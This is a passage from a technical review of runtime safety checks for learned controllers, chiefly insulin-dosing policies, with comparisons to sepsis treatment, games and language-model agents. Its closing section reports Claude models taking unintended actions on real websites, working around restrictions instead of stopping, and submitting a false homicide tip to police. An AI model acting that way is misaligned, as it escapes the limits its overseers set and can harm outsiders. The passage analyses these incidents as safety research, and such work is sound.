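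The forecasts cover only 30 minutes. The paper gives the lower cut-off as 54 mg/dL in some places and 70 mg/dL in another. The limiter starts working once the forecaster's typical error for a single step falls to 15 mg/dL, but the design leaves no margin for forecast error. If errors are equally likely in both directions, true glucose will be below 70 mg/dL about half the time when the forecast is exactly 70.

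The backup rule, nearly the same multiplier that Zhao and colleagues used, is a larger problem. In one description of the limiter, a forecast above 250 mg/dL also makes a sequence unsafe. Under that rule, if the sensor froze at 300 mg/dL, every sequence would start in the unsafe zone, and the backup would take over and enlarge the overdose, as in Zhao and colleagues' design.

In simulation, the limiter raised time in range from 69.97% to 72.51% in adults and from 53.17% to 55.21% in children. Time below 70 mg/dL rose slightly in adults, from 1.43% to 1.62%, so their gain came from spending less time with high glucose. The policy also learned from the doses the limiter selected, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from training and how much from checking each dose.

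In children, the standard dosing formula with announced meals kept glucose in range 66.47% of the time, much more than the learned controller did. But it also left glucose below 70 mg/dL for 7.95% of the time, compared with 3.21% for the learned controller. Huang and colleagues suspect that the forecasts were poor in children, whose glucose changes faster. Kwon and colleagues' forecaster also had its largest errors in children. If both the policy and the forecaster perform poorly in children, the check is least reliable for the patients who need it most.

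### Staying safe within stated bounds

Another approach proves, without a learned forecast, that glucose stays in a safe range for every patient within stated bounds. *Glycemic Safety Tube* (Singh, Basu and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard three-equation model of glucose, the delayed action of insulin, and insulin in the blood. The proof assumes a known range for each of the patient's physiological rates, a known maximum for how fast meals raise glucose, and known limits on errors in estimating the patient's condition.

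Their controller calls for no insulin action in the lower half of the safe range and steadily more in the upper half. For a range of 70 to 180 mg/dL, insulin action would start at 125 and reach its maximum at 180. Two further stages calculate the insulin level needed in the blood and how fast the pump should run. The guarantee holds if six inequalities are true. Some require enough insulin to handle the largest meal, and others that insulin clears quickly enough once the pump stops.

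One inequality requires that at 70 mg/dL, the lower edge of the range, the body raises glucose faster than the remaining insulin lowers it. With a resting level of 120 mg/dL and the average restoring rate of 0.028 per minute, the body raises glucose by 0.028 × 50 = 1.4 mg/dL per minute, so the remaining insulin must lower it by less than that. If a patient's restoring rate is half the average, the limit drops to 0.7 mg/dL per minute.

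This guarantee is stronger than a statistical one because it covers every moment and every patient within the bounds. Its assumptions are also explicit, which makes it easier to see what could break it. For example, exercise that draws glucose out of the blood would act like a negative meal, which the assumptions exclude. The limits on estimation error are less reliable. Singh and colleagues set them at three standard deviations, calculated by a filter that uses average patient values. Normally distributed errors exceed that limit about 0.27% of the time, or roughly once every 1.3 days at 288 readings a day, and a frozen sensor can keep the error above it for hours.

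The safety tube is itself a controller and does not screen a learned policy's doses. Developers could still use it alongside a policy, as the simpler controller that takes over when the policy proposes an unsafe dose.

### Switching while recovery is possible

Control engineers have long used that arrangement, which they call the Simplex design. A high-performance controller runs the system, and a switch hands control to a simpler, better understood one while the simpler one can still keep the system safe. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) adapted the design to neural-network controllers and included an artificial pancreas among its case studies. Its version also lets the network take back control later and retrains it on the situations that caused the switch.

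For insulin, the timing of the switch matters more than the quality of the standby controller, since the most cautious thing any pump can do is stop. A situation is recoverable only if glucose would stay above 70 mg/dL with no further extra insulin. As in barrier-based training, this can be checked from glucose *G*, insulin on board *I* and the correction factor *F*. Ignoring food, the switch should accept a dose *u* only if

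*G* − *F* × (*I* + *u*) ≥ 70

At 140 mg/dL with no insulin on board and a correction factor of 50, the largest acceptable dose is 1.4 units. This rule would reject the 2-unit dose that passed the two-hour forecast, because it counts the insulin's full effect, however long that takes. It would also reject most mealtime boluses unless the formula added the expected rise from food, which would again make a skipped meal dangerous.

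Like barrier-based training, the rule fails if *F* is wrong. Using the highest plausible factor for everyone would protect insulin-sensitive patients, but a factor of 120 would cut the permitted dose at 140 mg/dL to 0.58 units, even for people who could safely take more.

### Faults that defeat the policy and the check together

A check adds the most protection when it works on the inputs that cause the policy to fail. Two kinds of unexpected input show how far these designs differ:

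| Design | What it relies on | Patient unusually sensitive to insulin | Sensor frozen at 300 mg/dL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwon and colleagues' shield | Learned two-hour forecast | Adapts slightly from recent data | Every forecast starts at 300 |
| TSODE | Learned 30-minute forecast and fixed limits | Calibration may not apply | Only limits that ignore the reading still work |
| Risk gating | Learned risk of each dose | May underestimate the risk | Low glucose looks unlikely |
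| Huang and colleagues' limiter | Learned 30-minute forecast and a backup rule | Trained separately for each patient | The backup rule may raise the dose |
| Safety tube | Bounds on physiology, meals and errors | Safe if within the bounds | Breaks the bound on errors |
| Simplex switch | A model of which states are recoverable | Safe if the model allows for it | Accepts up to 4.6 units |

Several designs partly protect an unusual patient because they use information that the policy lacks, such as a wider range of possible bodies or a model fitted to that person. None detects the frozen sensor by itself, because each starts from the same reading as the policy. At a true glucose of 120, the Simplex rule should accept no more than 1 unit.

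Shared faults also limit how much a better forecast can achieve. Suppose a policy proposes a dangerous dose once in 1,000 decisions, and the check misses 1% of them at random. Then one dangerous dose would get through per 100,000 decisions. Now suppose that a tenth of the dangerous proposals come from false readings that also defeat the check. The rate rises to about one in 9,200, and false readings account for over 90% of the dangerous doses that get through. Making the forecaster ten times better on accurate readings would only reduce the rate to about one in 9,900. A second source of information, such as a finger-prick test, would help more, as would a dose cap that doesn't depend on the reading.

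## Detecting unfamiliar inputs and choosing a fallback

A dose cap limits an overdose even if the fault that caused it goes undetected. A system can also try to recognise when an input is unlike those in training, and then stop using the policy. This requires deciding both whether the input is unfamiliar and what the pump should do if it is. Even a detector that catches every frozen sensor is of little use if the pump then waits for instructions from someone who is asleep.

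Because many unfamiliar inputs are harmless, the system usually has to respond without knowing whether there is any danger.

### How detectors work and what they miss

A detector gives each input a score and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The simplest score is the Euclidean distance between the current history of readings and the nearest history in the training data. A related method fits a probability distribution to the training data and flags inputs with low probability density. Both methods easily catch a glucose reading of zero.

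A detector that measures the distance between a new glucose history and those in training can miss a frozen sensor. Suppose noise adds an independent error of about 5 mg/dL to each reading, and one training history followed the same underlying glucose curve as the new one. If both histories contain 48 ordinary noisy readings, they lie about √(48 × 50), or 49 mg/dL, apart. If half of the new readings are instead frozen at the level of the curve, those readings contain no noise, and the distance falls to √(24 × 50 + 24 × 25), or about 42 mg/dL. The faulty history therefore looks more familiar than an ordinary one. Adding past doses to the comparison helps only if heavy dosing at a steady high reading was rare in training.

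The score can also be the disagreement within an ensemble, a group of networks that developers train on the same data from different random starting weights. Recommended doses of 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 units suggest a familiar input, while 0, 2 and 8 suggest an unfamiliar one. But given a false reading of 300 mg/dL, all the networks may recommend about 3.6 units, because that was the right dose for a true 300 in training. The networks can also agree on a wrong dose because they all make the same mistake.

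Bayesian methods measure uncertainty within one network by treating its weights as uncertain and calculating the dose under many plausible values. A wide range of doses indicates high uncertainty, but a false reading that looks ordinary produces a narrow range, as it does with an ensemble.

Another approach compares forecast glucose with the readings that follow, so it can identify an unusual patient from their response to insulin. If a quarter of the remaining insulin acts each hour, one unit should lower glucose in the first hour by 12.5 mg/dL for someone with a correction factor of 50 and by 30 mg/dL for someone with a factor of 120.

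The same comparison takes longer to reveal a frozen sensor. After a dose of 3.6 units, the forecast fall in the next five minutes is only about 4 mg/dL, well within ordinary error. If each forecast starts from the latest reading, the detector has to add up these small errors to find that 45 mg/dL of expected fall is missing after an hour. Eating nine grams of carbohydrate would produce the same gap, so a threshold high enough to avoid false alarms after ordinary meals may also miss a frozen sensor.

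| Detector | Likely to catch | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Distance or density | Rare or impossible readings | Frozen sensors, and unusual patients with ordinary readings |
| Ensemble disagreement | Situations where the training data allow several answers | False but ordinary-looking readings, and errors the networks share |
| Bayesian uncertainty | Inputs that widen the range of plausible doses | False but ordinary-looking readings |
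| Forecast against readings | Unexpected responses to insulin | Faults before insulin has acted, slow sensor drift, and gaps that a meal could explain |

### Uncertainty in insulin policies

An early insulin controller used uncertainty to adjust the dose instead of raising an alarm. In *MPC-guided Imitation Learning of Neural Network Policies for the Artificial Pancreas* (2020), Chen, Paoletti and colleagues trained a network to copy an MPC controller. The MPC controller received the virtual patient's true internal state, while the network received noisy sensor readings, past doses and meals. Both also received the correct sizes and times of upcoming meals, which makes the task easier than it would be in real life.

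The network used dropout, which switches off a random share of its units, here 20%, during training. Developers normally turn dropout off afterwards, but Chen and colleagues left it on and ran the network 47 times for each decision, producing 47 slightly different doses. They sorted the doses by size and chose one according to the latest glucose reading. With a safe range of 70 to 180 mg/dL, they would choose roughly the fifth smallest dose for a reading of 80 and roughly the fifth largest for a reading of 170.

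Suppose the 47 doses average 0.5 units, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The rule gives about 0.37 units at a glucose level of 80 mg/dL and 0.63 at 170. If the network is less certain and the standard deviation is 0.3, the rule gives about 0.11 and 0.89. Greater uncertainty therefore reduces the dose when glucose is near the low end and increases it when glucose is near the high end.

Chen and colleagues argue that the larger dose poses no safety threat, because glucose is then far from the hypoglycaemia threshold. That holds only if the reading is accurate. If the sensor is frozen at 300 mg/dL, the rule selects the largest of the 47 doses, and that dose increases with the network's uncertainty.

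In simulation, the rule performed well. The table shows time in range over 90 simulated days in each condition, with time below 70 mg/dL in brackets:

| Test patients | Dropout off | Average of 47 doses | Dose chosen by the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same patient as in training | 85.4% (0.21%) | 86.3% (0.23%) | 91.7% (0.13%) |
| Same patient, with a body that changes over time | 82.7% (0.53%) | 86.3% (0.33%) | 91.7% (0.05%) |
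| Many different patients | 82.6% (0.45%) | 85.5% (0.32%) | 85.6% (0.04%) |

For the varied patients, the rule hardly changed time in range compared with averaging the doses, but it cut time below 70 mg/dL from nearly five minutes a day to less than one. Some of this benefit may not come from detecting unfamiliar inputs, because the rule always chooses a smaller dose when the reading is near the lower limit. The comparison doesn't show whether a fixed reduction would have worked as well.

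The uncertainty was less reliable as a detector. It rose clearly for the varied patients, but not significantly when the original patient's body changed over time, even though that change more than doubled the time below 70 mg/dL for the network without dropout. A developer relying on the uncertainty to detect such a change could have missed it.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Automatic Insulin Delivery in Type I Diabetes*, a paper from a 2022 workshop at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, applied a similar idea to a policy that did learn by reinforcement. It trained the policy with evolution strategies, a method that tries random changes to a network's weights and moves towards those that score best. It then added a measure of the policy's uncertainty and illustrated how this could make an insulin device safer. The measure requires no further training, so developers could easily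 add it to a finished policy, but it would still depend on the readings that the policy receives.

### Whether the alarm comes in time

A detector has to raise the alarm in time to prevent the harm. Haider and colleagues tested this with the robot arm that moves a box. They trained three detectors on 100 ordinary runs. One measured the distance to the nearest familiar state, another predicted the next several states from the sequence so far, and the third predicted the next state from the current state and the arm's action. The researchers then changed the task in five ways, such as making the box 20 times heavier or replacing it with a sphere.

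The detectors did almost equally well on a standard measure, which is the chance that a detector scores a step from a changed task as stranger than a step from the ordinary task. Their averages were 0.90, 0.89 and 0.90.

To check whether the alarms were early enough, Haider and colleagues replayed every run that ended in a dangerous drop. They stopped the arm earlier each time until stopping prevented the drop. On average, the arm had to stop between 10 and 20 steps before the drop, depending on the change. Stopping could have prevented 151 of the 198 drops, but only 27 of 68 when the box was sliding, probably because a sliding box can fall off the table by itself.

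| Result | Nearest state | Sequence prediction | Prediction from state and action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm in time, heavy box | 10% | 13% | 43% |
| Alarm in time, box near the edge | 92% | 67% | 75% |
| Alarm in time, average of all five changes | 52% | 55% | 65% |
| False alarms, average of all five changes | 85% | 84% | 81% |

A detector that looks at single states can detect an unusual starting position immediately. A heavy box looks like any other until the arm lifts it, so a detector has to compare the action's actual effect with the predicted effect. The same comparison is needed for a patient who is unusually sensitive to insulin, because the sensitivity shows only after a dose.

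The false-alarm rates are high partly because Haider and colleagues counted an alarm as false whenever no preventable drop followed, even if the detector had correctly recognised a changed task. The figures therefore show that recognising an unfamiliar input is a poor way to predict an accident, not that the detectors confuse familiar and unfamiliar inputs 80% of the time.

For insulin, the last useful moment can come before the dose, because a later alarm can prevent only the next one.

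Recent work on robots also monitors what the policy does. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes two checks that don't need examples of past failures. The first detects inconsistent behaviour in policies that plan several actions at a time. Successive plans overlap, and if the overlapping parts differ widely, the policy is behaving erratically. The second uses a model that interprets images and text to judge whether the robot is making progress on its task.

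If a glucose sensor froze, a progress check would be more useful than a consistency check. An insulin policy that receives 300 mg/dL every five minutes may request the same correction each time, so its behaviour would look consistent. The progress check would detect that repeated doses had failed to lower the reading.

### A hundred false alarms a year

If a detector wrongly flags 0.1% of a sensor's 288 readings a day, the number of false alarms in a year is

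288 × 365 × 0.001 ≈ 105

or about two a week. If the errors are independent, a quarter of all days will include at least one. Suppose that a dangerous sensor fault occurs twice a year and the detector catches 90% of them. Fewer than 2% of its alarms will then be genuine, and the user may reasonably start to ignore them.

To limit false alarms to one a year, the detector would have to wrongly flag no more than about one reading in 105,000. By the rule of three, developers would need about three years of ordinary readings without a false alarm to show with 95% confidence that it met this target. With a stricter threshold, the detector would also miss more real faults.

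Another remedy is to wait for several flagged readings in a row, such as three. But sensor errors tend to persist. If each wrongly flagged reading has a 50% chance of being followed by another, the user would get about 13 false alarms a year, each at least ten minutes after the first flag. If errors were independent, three wrongly flagged readings in a row would occur about once in 9,500 years.

A rule for one known fault, such as a stuck sensor, can do much better. Suppose one reading in five equals the reading before it by chance, independently of the others. An alarm after six identical readings would then be false roughly 30 times a year, and an alarm after ten about once in 20 years. By the tenth reading, the sensor has been stuck for 45 minutes, so a dose cap still has to limit the harm until then. The rule would also wrongly flag a working sensor that stays at its maximum of 400 mg/dL,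 and it would miss a sensor that drifts.

### When stopping insulin did harm

The harm from a false alarm depends on the action that follows it. Stopping insulin prevents an overdose but can also cause serious harm, as a recall of Tandem Mobi insulin pumps shows. According to Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026), a report on the agency's notice, some of these pumps raised false alarms for an occlusion, a blockage that prevents insulin from flowing, and then suspended delivery until the user acknowledged the alarm and resumed treatment. By 28 October 2026, Tandem had reported 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths associated with the problem.

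These alarms were built into the pump rather than produced by a learned detector, and the figures do not measure how often such alarms lead to injury. They do show the danger of a fallback that only the user can end. Suspending delivery does little extra harm when a tube really is blocked, because the insulin isn't getting through anyway, but after a false alarm the suspension itself deprives the patient of insulin, as a real blockage would.

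FDA's *Insulin Pump Correction* describes an earlier Mobi recall involving a software check on the motor that makes the pump vibrate for alerts but delivers no insulin. When the check falsely signaled a motor failure, the pump stopped delivering insulin and lost its connection to the glucose sensor. Tandem had reported four serious injuries and no deaths by 4 November 2025, and it advised users to keep a backup method of insulin delivery ready.

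### Choosing what to do instead

The right fallback depends on what has gone wrong, which most detectors don't identify.

| Fallback | Best suited to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| No insulin | A suspected overdose | Glucose keeps rising |
| Programmed basal rate | An unreliable sensor between meals | Does not correct high or low glucose |
| Conventional controller | A faulty policy with accurate readings | Repeats the error if the reading is false |
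| Handing over to the person | A cause that the data cannot reveal | The person may be asleep or unable to respond |

In FDA's record of the Control-IQ+ recall, the fallback is the programmed basal rate, which does not depend on the glucose sensor. That rate can still be wrong for someone who is ill or has just exercised, and the pump keeps delivering insulin at that rate even when glucose is already low.

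If the sensor works and only the learned policy is at fault, a conventional controller gives better control because it can respond to meals and high readings. If the sensor is frozen, however, a PID controller can also overdose the patient, because switching controllers does not correct the sensor fault.

The length of a suspension matters as much as the decision to suspend. Suppose an alarm sounds at night for someone whose true glucose is 120 mg/dL, whose basal rate is 0.83 units an hour and whose correction factor is 50. Each hour without basal insulin eventually raises glucose by about 42 mg/dL. The alarm may be false, or a sensor fault may already have led the pump to give 1.5 unneeded units. This rough calculation, which ignores food and the body's own responses, gives the eventual glucose level in mg/dL:

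| Response | False alarm | 1.5 unneeded units on board |
|---|---|---|
| Programmed basal rate throughout | 120 | 45 |
| No insulin for one hour, then the basal rate | 162 | 87 |
| No insulin for seven hours | 412 | 337 |

A one-hour pause keeps the person in range in both cases, while each of the simpler responses does harm in at least one. The best length depends on how much unneeded insulin is likely, and with three extra units, an hour would be far too short. But a pause that ends automatically avoids the worst feature of the Mobi suspensions, which was that someone had to wake up to end them.

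### Keeping a fallback available

Some fallbacks work only if the system has prepared for them. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) gives the example of a delivery drone that uses a neural network to recognise obstacles. If the network becomes unreliable, the drone may be unable to land safely because it is above trees or a road.

Their controller therefore makes two plans at every step, one to continue the flight and one to reach safety without using the network. It takes an action only if the second plan will still work afterwards. That plan must end in a "recovery set", a group of states in which the system can remain safe without the lost information. A drone that has landed in a field is in such a state, because it no longer needs to detect obstacles.

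The controller also has to decide when to switch to a fallback plan. Sinha and colleagues set a limit on the error that normal operation can tolerate, then use trial runs in the new conditions to choose an alarm threshold so that the alarm detects larger errors with high probability. Raising the limit makes the controller more cautious in normal use, but lowering it makes the controller abandon the task more often.

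One test of the fallback-safe controller used a simulated aircraft that steers along a runway by camera. The network had learned from images taken on clear mornings. With an ordinary controller, the aircraft left the runway in all 20 runs after it started to rain. The fallback-safe controller kept the aircraft safe with few false alarms, and calibrating the alarm took far fewer examples than training the network.

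For insulin, the closest equivalent of a landed drone is a person who isn't eating, has glucose in range and receives the right basal rate. The controller could give an extra dose only if switching to the basal rate immediately afterwards would still be safe. This resembles the Simplex rule, with an allowance *e* for sensor error:

*G* − *e* − *F* × (*I* + *u*) ≥ 70

With a reading *G* of 140 mg/dL, no insulin on board (*I*), a correction factor *F* of 50 and an allowance of 20 mg/dL, the largest permitted dose *u* is 1 unit. If the sensor fails right after that dose, the pump can switch to the basal rate, and glucose should settle at 70 mg/dL or above.

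The rule protects against later failures, but it does not make an existing false reading safe. At a frozen reading of 300 mg/dL, it permits 4.2 units even if true glucose is 120. The protection depends on an alarm sounding once the sensor error exceeds 20 mg/dL, before the controller gives the dose. Sinha and colleagues' guarantee depends on calibration runs that resemble the failures to come. It also assumes that the fallback's information stays accurate, but a leaking infusion site would make the dose record false.

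### Asking for help

A person can supply information the controller lacks, such as a finger-prick reading or whether they skipped dinner. In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut proposes that AI agents recognise when they are uncertain and ask for help, so that nobody has to supervise them constantly. Because people take time to respond, the agent should act cautiously until help arrives.

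In one experiment, Plaut and collaborators used CoinRun, a video game in which the agent must reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level, and the agent collected it about 95% of the time. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the right-hand wall. They then let the agent hand control to an expert for the rest of a level and compared ways of deciding when to do so.

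Ensemble disagreement and a method that draws a boundary around familiar inputs did no better than handing over at random. Plaut suggests that a small coin in a new place is a subtler change than these detectors usually face. One of the two best methods asked for help when the policy gave no action a high probability. The other asked with a fixed probability at every step, so the longer the agent went without finishing, the more likely it was to have asked. Asking this way works in CoinRun because running to the wall does no damage, but an insulin controller could give a fatal overdose before asking.

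Plaut also describes a proof that an agent can learn to perform nearly as well as a human mentor while asking for help less and less often, even if some mistakes are irreparable. For example, if the number of requests grew with the square root of the number of decisions, the agent would ask 100 times in its first 10,000 decisions and 1,000 times in its first million. The proof assumes that the agent can measure exactly how similar two situations are, and that what it learns in one applies to others like it. This assumption fails when two patients have identical histories but different sensitivity to insulin.

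A related result covers an agent that has no mentor and can choose not to act. It gradually tries its policy in less familiar situations and abstains where the risk is too high. In the proof, abstaining always scores zero. That makes sense for a robot that can safely stand still, but not for an insulin controller, because each further hour without insulin does more harm than the last to someone with type 1 diabetes.

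An insulin pump that alerts the user to an unfamiliar input needs a fallback that is safe for as long as the user might take to respond. At two false alarms a week, about 35 a year would sound during eight hours of nightly sleep. Waking the user each time gives them a chance to check the sensor, but they also learn that the alarm is usually wrong. If they sleep through it, the pump has to operate without a response until morning.

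## The same problem outside insulin dosing

Insulin dosing is a comparatively easy case for a runtime constraint, for five reasons. The action is a single number, so one comparison can enforce a cap. Developers know that too much insulin is more dangerous in the short term than too little, so a rule that can only reduce the dose usually errs on the safer side. A brief fallback exists, because most people can go without insulin for an hour or receive their programmed basal rate. Decisions come minutes apart, which leaves time to calculate a forecast and to make up soon afterwards for a dose that was too small. Developers can also use credible simulators to provoke thousands of overdoses without hurting anyone.

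Other systems lack some of these features. The table compares an insulin pump with a program that recommends treatment for sepsis, agents that play simple games containing lava, and language-model agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks that people describe in ordinary language.

| Feature | Insulin pump | Sepsis treatment | Lava games | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | One dose | 25 combinations of two treatments | One of a few moves | Almost any text or command |
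| Acute harm | Mainly from too much | From too much or too little of either | Depends on where the lava is | Depends on the task |
| Brief fallback | Short pause or basal rate | None that suits every patient | Standing still, except in mid-air | Usually ending the task |
| Time for a check | Minutes | Enough for a doctor to review | As long as the game can wait | As long as the task can wait |
| Simulator | Credible | None of high quality | The game itself | Test environments that may differ from real use |

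The known direction of harm is probably the most useful of the five. With it, an engineer can limit an overdose without knowing the right dose. In sepsis care, whether more or less treatment is safer depends on the patient's condition, so a rule has to account for that condition first.

### Sepsis, where both errors are dangerous

In 2018, a laboratory at Imperial College London published the AI Clinician, a policy trained by reinforcement learning on hospital records. It recommends doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors, which raise blood pressure by narrowing blood vessels. Untreated low blood pressure can lead to organ failure and death. Too much vasopressor raises the risk of bleeding and stroke, and too much fluid can also damage organs.

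Researchers at Imperial and the University of York later examined the policy's safety. According to University of York's *Rewards and reprimands* (2022), the safety researcher Yan Jia identified one hazard as the lack of any hard-coded rule against obviously dangerous decisions. Doctors do not agree on the ideal treatment for sepsis, but the clinicians on the team could describe some decisions that were plainly dangerous. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, defined four and counted how often clinicians had made them in 984,269 recorded data points:

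| Dangerous decision | Patient's condition | Times the condition occurred | Times clinicians made the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No vasopressor and at most 20 mL of fluid an hour | Mean blood pressure below 55 | 29,089 | 15,630 (54%) |
| Maximum vasopressor dose | Mean blood pressure above 95 | 118,869 | 2,986 (3%) |
| No fluid | Mean blood pressure 55 or below, central venous pressure 5 or below | 661 | 356 (54%) |
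| Maximum fluid dose | Mean blood pressure 75 or above, central venous pressure 15 or above, more than 10 litres of fluid accumulated | 9,409 | 3,517 (37%) |

Pressures are in millimetres of mercury. Central venous pressure, which doctors measure in a large vein near the heart, is a rough guide to whether a patient has too little or too much fluid in circulation.

In three of the four scenarios, the original policy recommended dangerous decisions less often than clinicians made them. In the fourth, withholding fluid from patients with both pressures low, the difference was not statistically significant. The test treated every decision as independent, although many came from the same patients, so it probably overstated the certainty of the other three differences.

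The team then changed the reward. Originally it depended only on whether the patient was alive 90 days after admission to intensive care. Festor and colleagues subtracted 30 points whenever a recorded decision matched one of the four scenarios, and retrained the policy on the same kind of records. They found the figure of 30 by trial and error. The totals across all four scenarios were:

| Decision-maker | Dangerous decisions | Share of data points |
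|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 21,489 | 2.18% |
| Original policy | 20,079 | 2.04% |
| Retrained policy | 18,929 | 1.92% |

The retrained policy made 12% fewer dangerous decisions than the clinicians and about 6% fewer than the original policy. It recommended low doses of vasopressor more often, possibly to treat low blood pressure that the original policy would have left untreated. Its estimated value, the total reward it would earn based on the records, was 90, compared with 99.5 for the original policy and 0 for the clinicians. Some of the drop from 99.5 was inevitable because the new score included the penalties.

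These figures are weak evidence that either policy would treat patients more safely than doctors do. Some of the clinicians' "dangerous" decisions were probably deliberate. Clinicians were more likely to leave low blood pressure untreated in patients who were less ill by other measures, and they may purposely raise blood pressure after some kinds of brain haemorrhage. The records also included some patients near the end of life, for whom doctors had stopped active treatment. Festor and colleagues did not measure whether patients fared worse after the decisions they had labelled unsafe. They also counted the policies' recommendations on the training data, in situations that the clinicians' treatment had produced, and a policy that treated patients itself would lead to different situations.

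The new reward is a training-time measure, like the penalties and cost limits applied to insulin policies. It discourages dangerous decisions but doesn't forbid them, and 18,929 such recommendations remained even though the developers had defined each one exactly. A runtime rule could catch all of them if the measurements were right. In two of the scenarios, the rule would only need to lower the maximum dose of vasopressor or fluid when the patient's condition made a high dose dangerous. The other two involve too little treatment, so the rule would have to add some, which is riskier, as the insulin shield that forced correction boluses showed. Because a doctor makes the final decision here, the rule could give a warning instead.

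Neither the penalty nor such a rule covers dangers outside the list. At least five-sixths of the data points met none of the four patient conditions, so the new reward did not directly penalise any decision at those points. Festor and colleagues mention other hazards, such as giving fluid rapidly to someone with heart failure. A patient with a mean blood pressure of 57 also falls just outside the scenarios for low pressure, although 57 is hardly safer than 54. As in insulin dosing, a faulty sensor, for example one showing 80 when the true pressure is 50, would mislead both the policy and the rule.

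### Familiar dangers in new surroundings

A policy can also fail to avoid a danger that was present in training. Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) tested this at Oxford with two simple games in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*. Only the layout changed between training and testing, while the rules and the danger stayed the same.

The simpler game used a five-by-five grid with one lava square and one goal. An agent gained a point for reaching the goal and lost one for entering the lava, and either ended the game. Reaching the limit of 50 moves scored zero and counted as an acceptable failure. In the harder version, the agent at first saw only part of the grid and had to explore to find the goal.

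Kenton and colleagues trained agents on up to 1,000 layouts containing lava and tested them on new ones. The standard agent used a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates the value of each possible move, and chose the move with the highest estimate. Even after training on 1,000 layouts, it entered the lava in some new ones.

One remedy was to average the estimates of nine networks trained separately from different starting weights. Suppose one network wrongly values a move into lava at 0.9 and the other eight value it at −0.8. The average is about −0.61, so the agent is likely to choose another move. This works as long as most of the networks are right.

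Another remedy was a "blocker", a separate network that screened the agent's moves at runtime. After training the agent, the researchers trained the blocker on the stored moves to predict which would lead straight into lava. The blocker rejected any move whose predicted risk was too high, and the agent tried its next choice. If the blocker rejected every move, the game ended.

Both remedies considerably reduced the number of games that ended in lava, even with few training layouts. But with more than 100 training layouts, the agent with a blocker reached the goal less often than the standard agent, possibly because the blocker rejected too many safe moves. A false alarm does little harm in such a game, unlike in insulin dosing.

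The results were worse in a simplified version of CoinRun where lava was the only hazard. Kenton and colleagues trained five agents on each of four sets of 10 to 200 levels and combined the agents' choices, but the combined agent fell into the lava about as often as a single one. A jump takes about five steps to land, and the agent cannot change course in mid-air, so the fatal decision comes well before the fall. OATML, the Oxford research group behind the study, also suspects that combining the choices again at each step made the combined agent's movements incoherent.

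An insulin dose takes effect after a delay and can't be undone, so it is more like a jump in CoinRun than a move on the grid. Kenton and colleagues point out that their blocker learns to reject only the last move before a catastrophe, so it would miss an earlier action that made the catastrophe unavoidable. An insulin check that learned only from the doses given just before severe low blood sugar would have the same weakness.

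The five CoinRun agents were more useful as an alarm. When they had trained on only 10 levels, the spread of their estimates helped predict a fall one step ahead. It helped less ten steps ahead, or when the agents had trained on more levels. One step before a fall, the agent is usually already in the air, so a warning then is useful only if a person can do something that the agent cannot.

More varied training can help if the agent also uses it to recognise risk. *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings* (Zhang, Cheung and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent called CARL, which uses a model trained on a range of simulated environments. The model predicts the effects of actions and estimates how uncertain those predictions are. In a new environment, CARL uses the model to avoid actions that could lead to a catastrophe. It failed less often than strong alternatives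 in tests that included simulated driving and handling objects with a robot.

The difficulty remains in more recent work, including the 2026 benchmark in which Kwon and colleagues tested insulin policies on new virtual patients. Plaut's CoinRun experiment shows that disagreement between networks is an unreliable warning sign, perhaps because all the networks had learned to run to the right.

### Language-model agents

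A language-model agent can browse websites, fill in forms and run commands, so nobody can list all its unsafe actions in advance. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which its Claude models took unintended actions on real websites and servers, with minimal impact. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes the company as saying that in most of them the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In one case, the instructions prohibited several kinds of action but not the kind the model took, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour. *Anthropic cuts web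 access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) points out that the company did not give the number of incidents or the share of runs affected, so the cases do not show how common the problem is.

Language-model agents resemble a trained insulin controller in that their actions change what they observe next, and false information can mislead them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. The safeguards can also be similar. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that blocks a flagged action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person, which amounts to a shield with a fallback. The comparison fails because an insulin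 policy can affect the patient only through the dose, so a cap on the pump limits everything it can do, whereas a language-model agent that meets a blocked command may find another with the same effect. Removing internet access is closer to a dose cap, because it rules out a whole class of actions without anyone having to list them. An agent can also work around a restriction without meeting an unfamiliar input, so these incidents are only weak evidence about how trained policies respond to such inputs.
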